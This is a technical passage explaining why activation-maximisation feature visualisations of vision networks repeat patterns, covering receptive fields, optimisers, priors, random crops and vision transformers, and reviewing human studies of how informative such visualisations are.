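A one-dimensional example is small enough to check by hand. The image has 12 pixels, $x_1$ to $x_{12}$, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), with zeros beyond both ends. The channel applies the detector $(-1, 2, -1)$ at every position and sets negative results to zero:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; 2x_i - x_{i-1} - x_{i+1}).$$

Each neuron detects a pixel that is brighter than its neighbours. One bright pixel on a dark background gives a response of 2, so the channel sum is 2. A second bright pixel two places away adds another 2. Both copies need the pixel between them to be dark, so they can share it. If the second bright pixel is next to the first, each response falls to 1 and the sum stays at 2.

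Alternating dark and bright pixels give six responses of 2, which sum to 12, the maximum for any image. When every pixel is either 0 or 1, the sum is twice the number of separate bright runs, and 12 pixels can contain at most six runs. Shades of grey cannot increase the maximum, because the sum is a convex function of the pixels and so reaches its maximum at an image where every pixel is 0 or 1.

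| Image, pixels 1 to 12 | Channel sum | Response of neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 6 | 2 |

Gradient ascent may not find the best arrangement. The third image in the table has only four copies, but every small change to it lowers the sum. Slightly brightening a dark pixel weakens the copy beside it but is not enough to create a new one. An optimiser that reaches this image stays there, so the number and spacing of the copies depend partly on the starting noise.

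The repetition also hides the size of the pattern. A different detector, $(1, -1, 1, -1, 1)$, responds most to three bright stripes separated by dark ones. Its maximum channel sum is 16, and the alternating image reaches it. The same image is therefore a correct channel visualisation for both a detector of single bright pixels and a detector of a striped pattern five pixels wide, so a viewer could not tell from the image which detector the channel applies.

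### What the same detector gives for one neuron

If the unit is instead the neuron at position 6 alone, its response with the original detector is $2x_6 - x_5 - x_7$ whenever that is positive. The derivative is 2 for pixel 6, −1 for pixels 5 and 7, and 0 for the other nine. Gradient ascent therefore brightens pixel 6, darkens its two neighbours and leaves the rest unchanged.

The first, fourth and last images in the table all give neuron 6 its highest possible response. The nine remaining pixels don't affect that response, so without a prior they keep the noise from which the optimisation started. A squared-norm penalty fades them, and a smoothness penalty blends them into their surroundings. Someone who didn't know the detector might think the bright bands at the ends of the last image were important, but they have no effect on the neuron.

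The channel's image and the neuron's image need different remedies. In the channel's alternating image, all the content matters, because darkening any bright pixel lowers the channel sum by 2, but the viewer cannot see where one copy of the pattern ends. A remedy therefore has to isolate one copy. Most of the neuron's image does not affect the neuron's activation, and the viewer cannot tell which part does, so a remedy has to mark or hide the surroundings of that part, for example with an opacity channel.

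### Why deep layers blur the difference

Only three of the image's twelve pixels affect the neuron because the detector is so narrow. In AlexNet, a neuron in the middle of the last convolutional stage has a receptive field 195 pixels wide, so about 24% of the pixels in a 224-pixel image still have no influence on it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that in later networks the field usually covers the entire image. Every pixel can then have a non-zero derivative, so what matters is how large it is.

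Luo and colleagues derived the fall-off by counting paths. In a one-dimensional network of $n$ layers, each with a filter two pixels wide and all weights equal to one, the derivative of the output with respect to pixel $t$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$. With ten layers, the middle pixel has 252 paths to the neuron and the outermost pixel has one. For filters of width $k$ with equal weights, the standard deviation of this influence is

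$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

With 24 layers of width-3 filters, the theoretical receptive field is 49 pixels wide, but $\sigma$ is only 4 pixels, so about 95% of the influence lies within 8 pixels of the centre.

Units in trained networks also respond mainly to part of their theoretical receptive field. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this part by hiding patches of images. For each channel of an AlexNet-like network, they took the images with the highest responses and made about 5,000 copies of each, hiding a different 11-by-11-pixel patch in every copy. They recorded how much the response changed, centred the resulting maps on the position of the neuron that had responded most, and averaged them.

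| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured width, network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 18 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 51 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60 |
| Fifth pooling | 195 | 70 |

A square 70 pixels wide covers about a tenth of a 224-pixel-square image, so roughly nine tenths of the visualisation of one such neuron would have little effect on its response. The 70 pixels is an average, and the standard deviation between channels in that layer was 22 pixels.

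In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) studied deeper networks using gradients instead of covering. They averaged the positive derivatives of the central neurons in the last 7 by 7 grid over many bird photographs and fitted a Gaussian curve. For ResNet-50, $\sigma$ was about 63 pixels, while the theoretical field was 427 pixels in the implementation they used. ResNet-152 has a theoretical field of 1,451 pixels, but its $\sigma$ was about 60.

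This conflicts with the growth that Luo and colleagues derived. Their theory describes filters with equal or random weights, and they found that training changes the effective field. Training a network to label street scenes widened its effective field from 100 pixels across to almost 150, compared with a theoretical field of 505. They also showed that skip connections, which let the signal bypass layers in a ResNet, make effective fields smaller. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) found, as Kim and colleagues did, that adding layers of small filters hardly widens a ResNet's effective field, and that using larger filters does widen it.

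With a $\sigma$ of 63 pixels, a pixel at the middle of the image's edge has about 21% of the central pixel's influence on the central neuron, and a pixel in the corner has about 4%. The same curve supports the explanation in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, because every pixel away from the borders has at least 94% of the maximum influence on the neuron nearest to it. These figures are averages over all channels, and the curve for an individual channel may be narrower or wider.

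Pixels that barely influence a unit can still be conspicuous in the image that maximises it. Suppose neuron 6 in the example also had a weight of 0.01 on pixels 3 and 9. The best image would make those two pixels as bright as pixel 6, because any positive weight pushes a pixel to its upper limit. Together they would raise the response by 1%, from 2 to 2.02. But with a strong enough squared-norm penalty, they would be only 1/200 as bright as pixel 6.

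A deep neuron adds up responses from many positions in the layer below, so its visualisation can fill the frame and even repeat a pattern. If the neuron has positive weights on one lower channel at several positions, copies of that channel's pattern at those positions all raise its response.

Images that maximise a channel in a deep layer contain fewer distinct copies. Neighbouring neurons in the last layer of ResNet-50 are 32 pixels apart, about half of $\sigma$, so they share most of their input. The channel has 49 neurons, but far fewer than 49 large patterns fit in the image without running into one another. Maximising a single neuron and maximising the whole channel can therefore give similar images, although only the neuron's image has a weakly relevant margin.

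The size of the margin varies with the architecture. *CAM Back Again* (2024) found that recent convolutional networks have much larger effective fields than ResNets. Filter size was only part of the cause, since some networks with 31-pixel filters had larger effective fields than others with 51-pixel filters. The 51-pixel filters were split into horizontal and vertical strips, which made the effective field look more like a cross. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) measures the effective field separately, because a model whose architecture connects all positions may still use mainly the nearby ones. The theoretical receptive field gives only an upper limit, so a researcher who wants to know how much of a neuron's visualisation is margin has to measure that neuron's influence.

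### Class logits

Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average over positions. The logit is then a weighted sum of these averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rearranged it into a sum over positions. With $w_{kc}$ the weight of channel $c$ for class $k$, and leaving out a constant bias,

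$$S_k(x) = \sum_c w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A_{ijc}(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} M_k(i,j), \qquad M_k(i,j) = \sum_c w_{kc}A_{ijc}(x).$$

The grid $M_k$ is called a class activation map. It acts as one more channel, with a detector for class $k$ that applies the same weights at every position. The logit is the average of this channel, so maximising it is a channel objective, and the explanation above for repeated copies applies here too. A second dog's head adds to the "dog" logit wherever it raises $M_k$, even if it has no body.

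Zhou and colleagues used the map to locate objects in photographs. On the 2014 ImageNet test set their error was 37.1%, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. The map would be less useful on a feature visualisation, because if the optimiser has placed fragments of the class all over the image, the map will be high at all of them.

They also compared averaging with global max pooling, which keeps only the largest response of each channel. To get a high average, a network has to respond to all the distinctive parts of an object, while one strongly distinctive part is enough for a high maximum. GoogLeNet had an error of 43.0% in locating objects in the validation photographs when trained with average pooling, and 45.3% when trained with max pooling. The difference is small but consistent with this argument. In the 12-pixel example, the maximum over positions would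 be 2 whether one pixel or six were bright.

Repeated fragments also appear in networks without average pooling, so it isn't the only cause. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) used CaffeNet, whose last three layers are fully connected and have separate weights for each position. The network's class images still contained several ostrich heads without bodies. The paper attributes this to the gradient, because a step that raises the "ostrich" response both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new fragments elsewhere. This can only happen if ostriches at many positions raise the response. The network probably learns to respond this way because animals appear in different places in its training photographs.

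### Do extra copies really raise the class score?

In an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), the same three researchers tested whether repeated copies raise a network's confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find images that AlexNet classified with high confidence, and many of these images repeated one element. Each image came from a CPPN, a small network that computes a colour from a pixel's coordinates. A CPPN produces repetition easily, for instance by passing a coordinate through a sine function, so the copies might have been a by-product of how the images were made. The researchers removed some of the copies by hand. In many images AlexNet's confidence fell slightly, so at least some of the copies had been raising it.

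The small size of the drop is hard to interpret because the confidence was a softmax probability, and many of the images scored close to 100%. At that level, even a large fall in the logit changes the probability very little. The drop in the logit would have been a better measure of what each copy contributed.

Ouarti and Carmona (2018), in *Out of the Black Box*, added copies of a pattern instead of removing them. They cut a patch with a high class probability from a photograph, placed it on a black image divided into a grid of 16 cells, and kept adding copies in cells where they raised the class probability. Across eight networks and 20 categories per network, the final probability was always higher than with the best single copy.

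The procedure accepted only improvements, so the probability could not have fallen. But the search would have stopped with one copy if no second position had helped. It never did, which is good evidence that repetition can raise a class score in very different architectures.

The effect of a copy also depended on its position. When Ouarti and Carmona chose cells to lower the probability, adding copies of the same patch lowered it. Even with a single copy, the best cell gave a probability 60 times as high as the worst cell, on average, for GoogLeNet and 2,262 times as high for ResNet-152. Both networks use global average pooling, which weights all positions in the last layer equally, but strides, padding and overlapping receptive fields make the earlier layers treat pixels unequally. The probabilities were also tiny, averaging about 1% for ResNet-152 even at the best cell, and they depend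 on the other 999 logits as well. The formula $mv/HW$ therefore helps explain why copies appear, but we shouldn't expect every copy to contribute the same amount.

### The comparison with texture synthesis

Repeated patterns are sometimes the goal. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to generate new images of a texture, such as gravel, from one example. A texture looks much the same everywhere, so they needed a description that ignored position. They ran the example through VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and computed how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responded at the same places:

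$$G_{cd} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ijc}\,A_{ijd}.$$

This table of numbers is the Gram matrix of the layer. The sum over $i$ and $j$ removes the information about where each response occurred, as the average does in a channel objective. The method starts from noise and changes the pixels by gradient descent until the new image has nearly the same Gram matrices as the example.

The full texture synthesis method matches about 852,000 numbers. Gatys and colleagues also tried matching only the average of each channel in five layers, a total of 1,024 numbers, and found that this already produced interesting textures. Texture synthesis brings many of these averages to given values, whereas activation maximisation with a channel objective pushes one of them as high as it can. Because the average doesn't depend on where in the image the channel responds, maximising it doesn't favour putting a pattern in one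 place over another.

Gatys and colleagues' result for an ordinary photograph is more informative for feature visualisation. The method kept small regions intact but scattered them, losing the overall layout. Adding deeper layers made the intact regions larger, which they attribute to those layers' wider receptive fields. By the same reasoning, the copies in a channel visualisation should be larger for deeper layers. Each copy may be coherent within the area that effectively influences one neuron, but the average does not constrain how the copies are arranged over larger distances.

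Such scrambling barely reduces a classifier's accuracy. A linear classifier that used only the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer put the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.7% of ImageNet photographs, against 88.6% for the complete network. A network can evidently recognise most objects without the positions in its last convolutional layer, so it is not surprising that disordered fragments can produce a high logit.

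Some information about position survives near the edges of the image. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the bottom left corner of a source image turned up near the same corner in the synthesised ones. They traced this to channels that were active only along the image's edges, and suspected that the cause was the zeros used to pad the network's input. Similarly, when the 12-pixel detector is given a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5, only the neurons at the two ends respond, because the zeros beyond the border act as dark neighbours. Patterns near the edges of a visualisation can therefore differ from the copies in the middle for reasons unrelated to the feature.

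Texture synthesis still works this way. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses a similar loss and notes that the loss does not preserve spatial structure. To get large-scale order, researchers have to change the statistic. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) adds a term that, as *Image Inpainting for High-Resolution Textures using CNN Texture Synthesis* (2017) describes it, compares each layer's maps with shifted copies of themselves. The new term still sums over all positions, but each product now involves two places a fixed distance apart, so it records something about their arrangement.

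To get several different images for one unit, *Feature Visualization* also uses Gram matrices, adding a diversity term that penalises similarity between those of the images. This encourages different textures and shapes, but rearranging the same responses within an image does not change the term. The term can therefore reveal another kind of pattern that excites the channel, but it does not penalise repeating that pattern across the image.

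## Do image priors and random transformations add to the repetition?

Most image priors allow a pattern to repeat but do not cause the repetition. They depend on an image's roughness or the strength of its frequencies, which are not affected by where a pattern is, and they do not limit how often it occurs. Random crops do encourage repetition, because they favour an image in which every region excites the unit by itself. A CPPN, which computes colours from coordinates, can also make repetition easy to produce.

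### Smoothness penalties

Moving a pattern to another part of the image does not change its total variation or its squared norm, as long as it stays clear of the edges. These penalties therefore have no preferred place for a pattern. They do grow with the number of copies, but only in proportion. If one copy adds $\rho$ to the penalty, $m$ well-separated copies give a channel objective of

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x) = m\left(\frac{v}{HW} - \lambda\rho\right).$$

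If the bracket is positive, each extra copy raises the score, and if it is negative, the best image has no copies, so no value of $\lambda$ makes exactly one copy the best choice.

The 12-pixel example shows the same thing. If the total variation includes the steps to the zeros beyond both ends, each separate bright run adds 2 to both the total variation and the channel sum. Each run therefore adds $2 - 2\lambda$ to the objective, so the best image has six runs when $\lambda$ is below 1 and is blank when $\lambda$ is above 1.

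A smoothness penalty can still affect how tightly the copies pack. Blurring spreads each copy's edges into its neighbours, so the copies may end up further apart than they would otherwise. The layout also varies by chance. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* notes that repeated runs with the same objective put landmarks such as eyes in different places.

### A gradient step in Fourier coordinates

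The Fourier parameterisation changes what each step does to the image, so in principle it could copy a pattern from one place to another. With plain gradient ascent it does not. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the pixels. Since $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $w \odot \mathcal{F}(g)$, leaving out the final sigmoid and a constant factor. A step of size $\epsilon$ along it changes the image by

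$$\Delta x = \epsilon\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(w^2 \odot \mathcal{F}(g)\big) = \epsilon\, k * g, \qquad k = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w^2),$$

where $*$ is convolution. Multiplying each frequency by a fixed weight is exactly what a blur does. The weights are largest for slow waves, so the kernel $k$ is broad, with a single peak in the middle. If $g$ is non-zero at only one pixel, the step adds one smooth blob around that pixel. The Fourier transform joins opposite edges of the image, so a blob near the left edge continues at the right one, but there is still only one blob.

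*Feature Visualization* states the same equivalence from the other side: blurring the gradient amounts to ordinary gradient descent in a different parameterisation.

### Faint copies in the first Adam step

The 2017 recipe uses Adam instead of plain gradient ascent, and Adam can displace a change as well as spread it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every parameter, $\hat m$ of the gradient and $\hat v$ of its square, and move the parameter by

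$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square. Every parameter therefore moves by the full step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, however small that gradient is.

A Fourier coefficient consists of two parameters, its real part and its imaginary part. When both move by $\alpha$, the phase of the change can only be 45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees. The first step thus rounds every phase to one of these four values. If $\varphi$ is the phase before rounding, the rounded change is proportional to

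$$\operatorname{sign}(\cos\varphi) + i\operatorname{sign}(\sin\varphi) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(e^{i\varphi} - \frac{1}{3}e^{-3i\varphi} + \frac{1}{5}e^{5i\varphi} - \cdots\right).$$

If the gradient is non-zero at only one pixel, at offset $n$ from the array's origin in the top left corner, the phase at each frequency is proportional to $n$. Multiplying every phase by a number therefore multiplies the offset by the same number. The first term gives the intended change at $n$. The second adds a copy near $-3n$ with a third of the strength and the opposite sign, so a bright blob produces a dark one. The third adds a copy near $5n$ with a fifth of the strength and the original sign. Copies that would fall outside the array wrap round to the other side.

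In an array 224 pixels square, a gradient at column 40, row 20 would produce a dark copy at column 104, row 164, and a fainter, bright copy at column 200, row 100. A gradient at the exact centre produces no displaced copies, because all the offsets wrap round to the centre.

This is a calculation, not a measured cause of imprinting, and the effect is probably small. Real gradients cover many pixels, and the effects of rounding do not simply add up across them. If the gradient forms a larger patch, the extra terms have the same offsets but change the patch's phases, so they may not look like the patch. Later steps average over several gradients, which random shifts cause to vary, and this should soften the rounding. The dark copy would also not excite a detector of bright spots.

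Repetition also appears without Adam, as in the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. A researcher could measure Adam's contribution by running Adam and plain gradient ascent from the same noise and counting the copies in each result. They could also recognise copies caused by rounding, because the positions of these copies depend on the corner of the array and not on the spacing of the network's neurons.

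### What MACO's fixed magnitudes determine

MACO fixes the magnitude $r$ of every Fourier coefficient, which determines the image's autocorrelation:

$$C(d) = \sum_p x(p)\,x(p+d) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r^2)(d).$$

Here $p$ runs over the pixels, and $C(d)$ measures how well the image matches itself after a shift of $d$ that wraps around at the edges. The value $C(0)$ is the total power of the image.

MACO's constraint works against repetition to the extent that it makes a strict tiling impossible. Identical copies at a regular interval would give a high autocorrelation at that interval, but MACO takes its magnitudes from an average over a dataset of different photographs, so no particular interval should stand out. For example, MACO could not produce the alternating 12-pixel image, which is the best image for its channel but has power only in the uniform background and the fastest wave.

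The placement of a pattern remains free, because shifting an image changes only its phases. The magnitudes do not settle how much of the image has content either. Consider two images of four pixels, with values measured from the average grey:

$$(1,\,0,\,0,\,0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac12\right).$$

Both have magnitude 1 at all four frequencies, but the first has a single bright pixel and the second is non-zero at every pixel. MACO can also produce copies that are irregularly spaced or differ in size, angle or detail, because such copies cause no strong peak in the autocorrelation.

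In practice, the constraint does not prevent repetition. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found highly repetitive patterns in class images from both MACO and the Fourier recipe, for a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer.

### Random shifts

A channel's neurons share their weights, so averaging one neuron's response over random shifts resembles averaging the channel's response over a small area. The two shifts in the 2017 recipe add up to at most 24 pixels in each direction, so the area is about 49 pixels wide. If the neuron's pattern is much smaller than that, several copies may fit into the area and raise the score, even though the researcher is optimising for a single neuron.

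Random shifts add little to the repetition when the objective is a channel's average activation, because that average already includes every position. A shift of 24 pixels barely changes the average, except through effects at the image borders.

### Random crops

MACO's crops have a much larger effect on which images score highly, because each enlarged crop has to excite the unit on its own.

Suppose that each crop has a quarter of the image's side length and is equally likely to be at any position inside the image. The left edge of a crop can then lie anywhere in the first three quarters of the width. The crop includes the middle of the width only if its left edge lies between one quarter and one half of the way across, which happens a third of the time. The same holds for the height, so the centre of the image falls in one crop in nine. A point an eighth of the side from two adjacent edges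 falls in only one crop in 36. A crop contains all of a pattern that is a tenth of the image's side in width and height at most one time in 25.

One small pattern at the centre that gives a response $v$ therefore adds only $v/9$ to the average over crops. Nine such patterns, placed at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the width and height, put one in every crop and raise the average to $v$. This applies to any unit, even one that would respond most strongly to a single object in view, because the network never receives the whole image at once.

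By default, Serre Lab's *Horama*, a PyTorch library with the code for MACO, optimises an image 1,000 pixels square for a network whose input is 224 pixels square, using crops that cover 20% to 25% of the image. If these percentages refer to the side, a crop is 200 to 250 pixels wide, about the size of the network's input. A person looking at the finished picture therefore sees the whole image, although the network received only crops of it. The library's Fourier method uses the same crops, so comparing the two methods in *Horama* would not show the crops' effect.

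The argument depends on how large the crops are and where they fall. Fel and colleagues give an average crop size of 25%. If that means a quarter of the area, each crop has half the image's side length and always includes the centre, so one central object could be enough for every crop. Crops that cluster around the centre would also reduce the reward for copies near the edges.

Another implementation, the Xplique library, shrinks its crops during the run. According to DEEL's documentation, *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the default crop size falls steadily from 50% of the image size to 5%, with 32 crops in each step. If these are again fractions of the side and the crops are positioned uniformly at random, a point at the centre lies in every crop at the start and in one in 361 at the end. The early steps could then establish a single large object, while the last ones would reward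 any detail that excites the unit on its own.

Fel and colleagues tested the crops by removing MACO's components one after another on FlexiViT:

| Version | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the opacity mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |

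Removing the crops made the images less like photographs by both scores. (The paper prints the change in FID as −91.1, but the score rose by that amount.) Neither score measures repetition, and the FID uses only the central 299 by 299 pixels of each 512 by 512 image, about a third of its area. An image could therefore improve on both scores while gaining copies. The logit was higher without crops, as would be expected if crops force a compromise, but almost any restriction on the search would lower the logit. A more direct test would be to count the separate peaks in the unit's activation map with and without crops.

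### Growing the image from its centre

The order in which the optimiser works on the pixels can also affect where features appear. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) first optimise a small patch at the centre of the image, then surround it with random noise and optimise the larger patch, repeating until it fills the frame. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, this kept a "Border Terrier" image coherent. Without it, most of the recognisable content scattered to the edges, which they attribute to the network's shift invariance. They also start at low resolution and enlarge the image in stages. Without this second technique, an image of a jay was split at its edges.

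These are individual examples, and the paper does not count copies, but they suggest that placement depends on the search when the objective does not specify it. The full method combines both techniques with random shifts and colour changes, in seven stages of 400 steps. For one vision transformer, other classifiers recognised the intended class in 77.0% of the method's images, compared with 35.2% for an older method based on penalties. For ResMLP, a network without convolutions or attention, the rates were 49.2% and 51.3% respectively. The gain depends on the network, and the rates do not show how much of it comes from the central start, because the method combines several changes.

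### Why vision transformers repeat patterns too

The explanation for copies in a convolutional network relies on the network using the same weights at every position, which gives it translation symmetry. A vision transformer does not strictly have this symmetry. It adds a position code to each image patch, so the same pattern can produce different responses in different places. Shifting the image by part of a patch also changes the contents of every patch.

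However, only the position codes in a standard vision transformer distinguish one place from another. Its later layers apply the same weights to every patch. Without the codes, any rearrangement of the patches would leave the sum of a feature's responses unchanged, which is a broader symmetry than a convolutional network has.

Largely the same group studied these models in a second paper. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, maximise the sum of one feature over all patches,

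$$a(x) = \sum_p (f_{l,i})_p,$$

where $f_{l,i}$ lists the values of feature $i$ in layer $l$, one for each patch $p$. This is a channel objective. It rewards copies if the feature responds to its pattern in many places, and the activation maps suggest that it does. In a photograph of a lizard on gravel, a feature in the fifth layer was active in almost all the rocky patches but not in those with the lizard. Every patch can receive information from the entire image from the first layer onwards, so the network must have learned to keep its responses local. The method also shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, twice the width of a patch in the main model, which averages out some of the remaining dependence on position.

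Class logits work similarly. A transformer classifier normally classifies an image using an extra token, the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. The researchers instead applied the trained classifier, without retraining it, to the final output of each image patch. Accuracy averaged 75.75% across the patches and reached 80.16% for the best one, compared with 84.20% for the class token. They conclude that the last layer mixes information from all the patches, much as average pooling does. A fragment of an object can then raise the logit from many places in the image. But the mixing depends on the image's content, so the contributions need not add up as evenly as they do under average pooling.

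When the researchers covered the objects in ImageNet photographs, their main transformer kept a normalised top-five accuracy of 31.6%, against 18.7% for ResNet-50. The network may therefore also use some of the background that appears in a transformer's class image.

Repetition can itself be what a unit detects. In a transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, one unit's visualisation showed a crowd of people. The photographs that activated it most each contained many copies of one object, but the kind of object varied between photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues infer that the repetition matters more than what is repeated. The visualisation alone could not have shown this, because a unit that detected individual people might also produce an image full of them.

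### Priors that do depend on position

A CPPN receives the coordinates of each pixel, so a few weights can produce copies across the whole image, whereas an optimiser that works on pixels has to build each copy separately. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images, those produced by CPPNs reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, while those evolved pixel by pixel reached only 21.59% after 20,000. The comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, because CPPNs also produce smooth shapes and symmetry. But in many of the CPPN images, removing copies slightly lowered the network's confidence, so both the prior and the objective probably favoured repetition.

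A generator trained on photographs should reduce repetition. A smoothness penalty is ten times as large for ten copies as for one. Under a distribution learned from photographs, the penalty for ten dogs' heads without bodies is likely to be far more than ten times the penalty for one, because such pictures are so rare. Photographers also tend to put one main subject near the middle of the frame, and a generator trained on their pictures will tend to do the same, so the object's position is weak evidence about the unit. A channel's objective counts every position equally, so a single bird in the centre probably reflects the generator's training photographs. This argument is based on the training data rather than on measurements.

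## Can people tell from these images where a unit responds?

Feature visualisations help people only a little in judging where a unit responds. In the most direct test so far, people who saw a unit's visualisations correctly judged which part of a photograph mattered more to the unit in 67% of trials. People who saw no explanation were correct in 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Photographs that excite the unit helped just as much as the visualisations.

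### The occlusion task

Zimmermann and colleagues designed this test in 2021 to check the main argument for activation maximisation, that it separates the causes of a response from what merely accompanies them. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the response. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph that strongly excites a channel and two copies of it, each with a square patch covering a different place. The participant had to choose which copy excites the channel more.

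The patches were 90 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, so each hid about 16% of the picture. For every photograph, the researchers tried all possible patch positions and used the two that produced the channel's lowest and highest responses. The correct answer therefore depends only on the network, and the difference between the two copies is as large as a patch of this size allows. The network's top five predictions before and after patching overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the patches did not simply disrupt its classifications.

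The 18 channels came from nine layers of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). Each of five groups of 50 crowdworkers saw a different kind of reference image for the channels. Two of the researchers also completed every trial, to estimate how well skilled and motivated people could do. The margins are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine feature visualisations (2017 recipe) | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
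| Nine photographs with the strongest responses | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
| Five such photographs and four visualisations | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Nine such photographs, blurred outside the most important square | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

Among the crowdworkers, only the group that saw no reference images differed significantly from the others. People made about a sixth fewer errors with the visualisations than without them.

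Without references, people were right 60% of the time, so they can often guess what matters to a channel they know nothing about. To see how, Zimmermann and colleagues tested some simple rules. Choosing the copy whose patch lies further from the centre was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Choosing the copy whose patch hides less contrast was right 63% of the time, and a model that predicts where people look was right 61% of the time.

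Another rule was to choose the copy that shows more of the main object. Three of the researchers labelled the photographs for this rule, but in 58 of the 180 trials they were unsure or disagreed. The rule scored 63% when the researchers' individual scores were averaged, and 70% when they took a majority vote. With the majority vote, the rule did slightly better than the crowdworkers did with any kind of reference, even though it uses no information about the channel.

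The participants' agreement with one another is more informative than their accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.33 among people who had seen photographs, 0.14 among people who had seen visualisations, and 0.28 among people who had seen neither. People who looked at the same synthetic images apparently drew different conclusions about where the channel responds. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more familiar with photographs and so use them more consistently.

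Accuracy also varied a lot between channels. Participants did well on a late channel that seems to respond to yellow and black, but worse than chance on a channel in the second of the nine layers. They tended to do better when the two copies produced very different responses. This is expected if a channel's response is an average over positions. If its pattern occurs all over a photograph, no single patch removes much of the response, and there is no clear answer to where the channel responds.

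### Choosing between two photographs

Largely the same group had run an earlier experiment with an easier task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two different photographs, one that strongly excites a channel and one that excites it very little, and asked which was which. People also saw nine reference images that maximise the channel's response and nine that minimise it. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations as references and 92% with photographs. With photographs they were also more confident, and 3.7 seconds faster on average when they answered correctly. Without references they were close to chance.

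A second experiment included 13 laypeople, who did about as well as ten experts. With the same number of reference images, accuracy was 72% for visualisations and 91% for photographs. With only one maximising image, as papers often present a unit, accuracy was 64% for visualisations and 73% for photographs. The researchers had also picked some channels because their visualisations looked easy to interpret, but these were only slightly easier than random ones.

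These results show that feature visualisations carry information about what a channel detects. The results provide little evidence about where it responds, because the two photographs differ in almost every respect. A participant who recognises a colour or texture anywhere in one of them can answer correctly. An image full of copies may be at least as useful for this as an image with one copy.

The advantage of photographs has held up in larger studies. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 260 crowdworkers, accuracy was 65% with visualisations and 84% with photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the experiment to nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Photographs were again more helpful for every network. Visualisations from a ResNet-50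 trained to resist adversarial examples helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more. Reducing the noise therefore seems to make visualisations more useful, though not as useful as photographs.

Scores in this task probably overstate how well people understand a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly exciting reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the minimally exciting references. The occlusion task doesn't have this weakness, because it included no minimally exciting images and its baseline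 came from a group that saw no references.

People did 9 to 19 points better with photographs than with synthetic images as references when choosing between whole photographs, but crowdworkers did equally well with both in the occlusion task. Context may explain the difference. Photographs that excite a grass detector may also show dogs, which helps when one of two new photographs contains a dog on a lawn, but is useless or misleading when the question is whether the dog or the lawn matters. If so, photographs lose their advantage in the occlusion task, where synthetic images should be better according to the argument for optimisation, but the synthetic images only matched the photographs.

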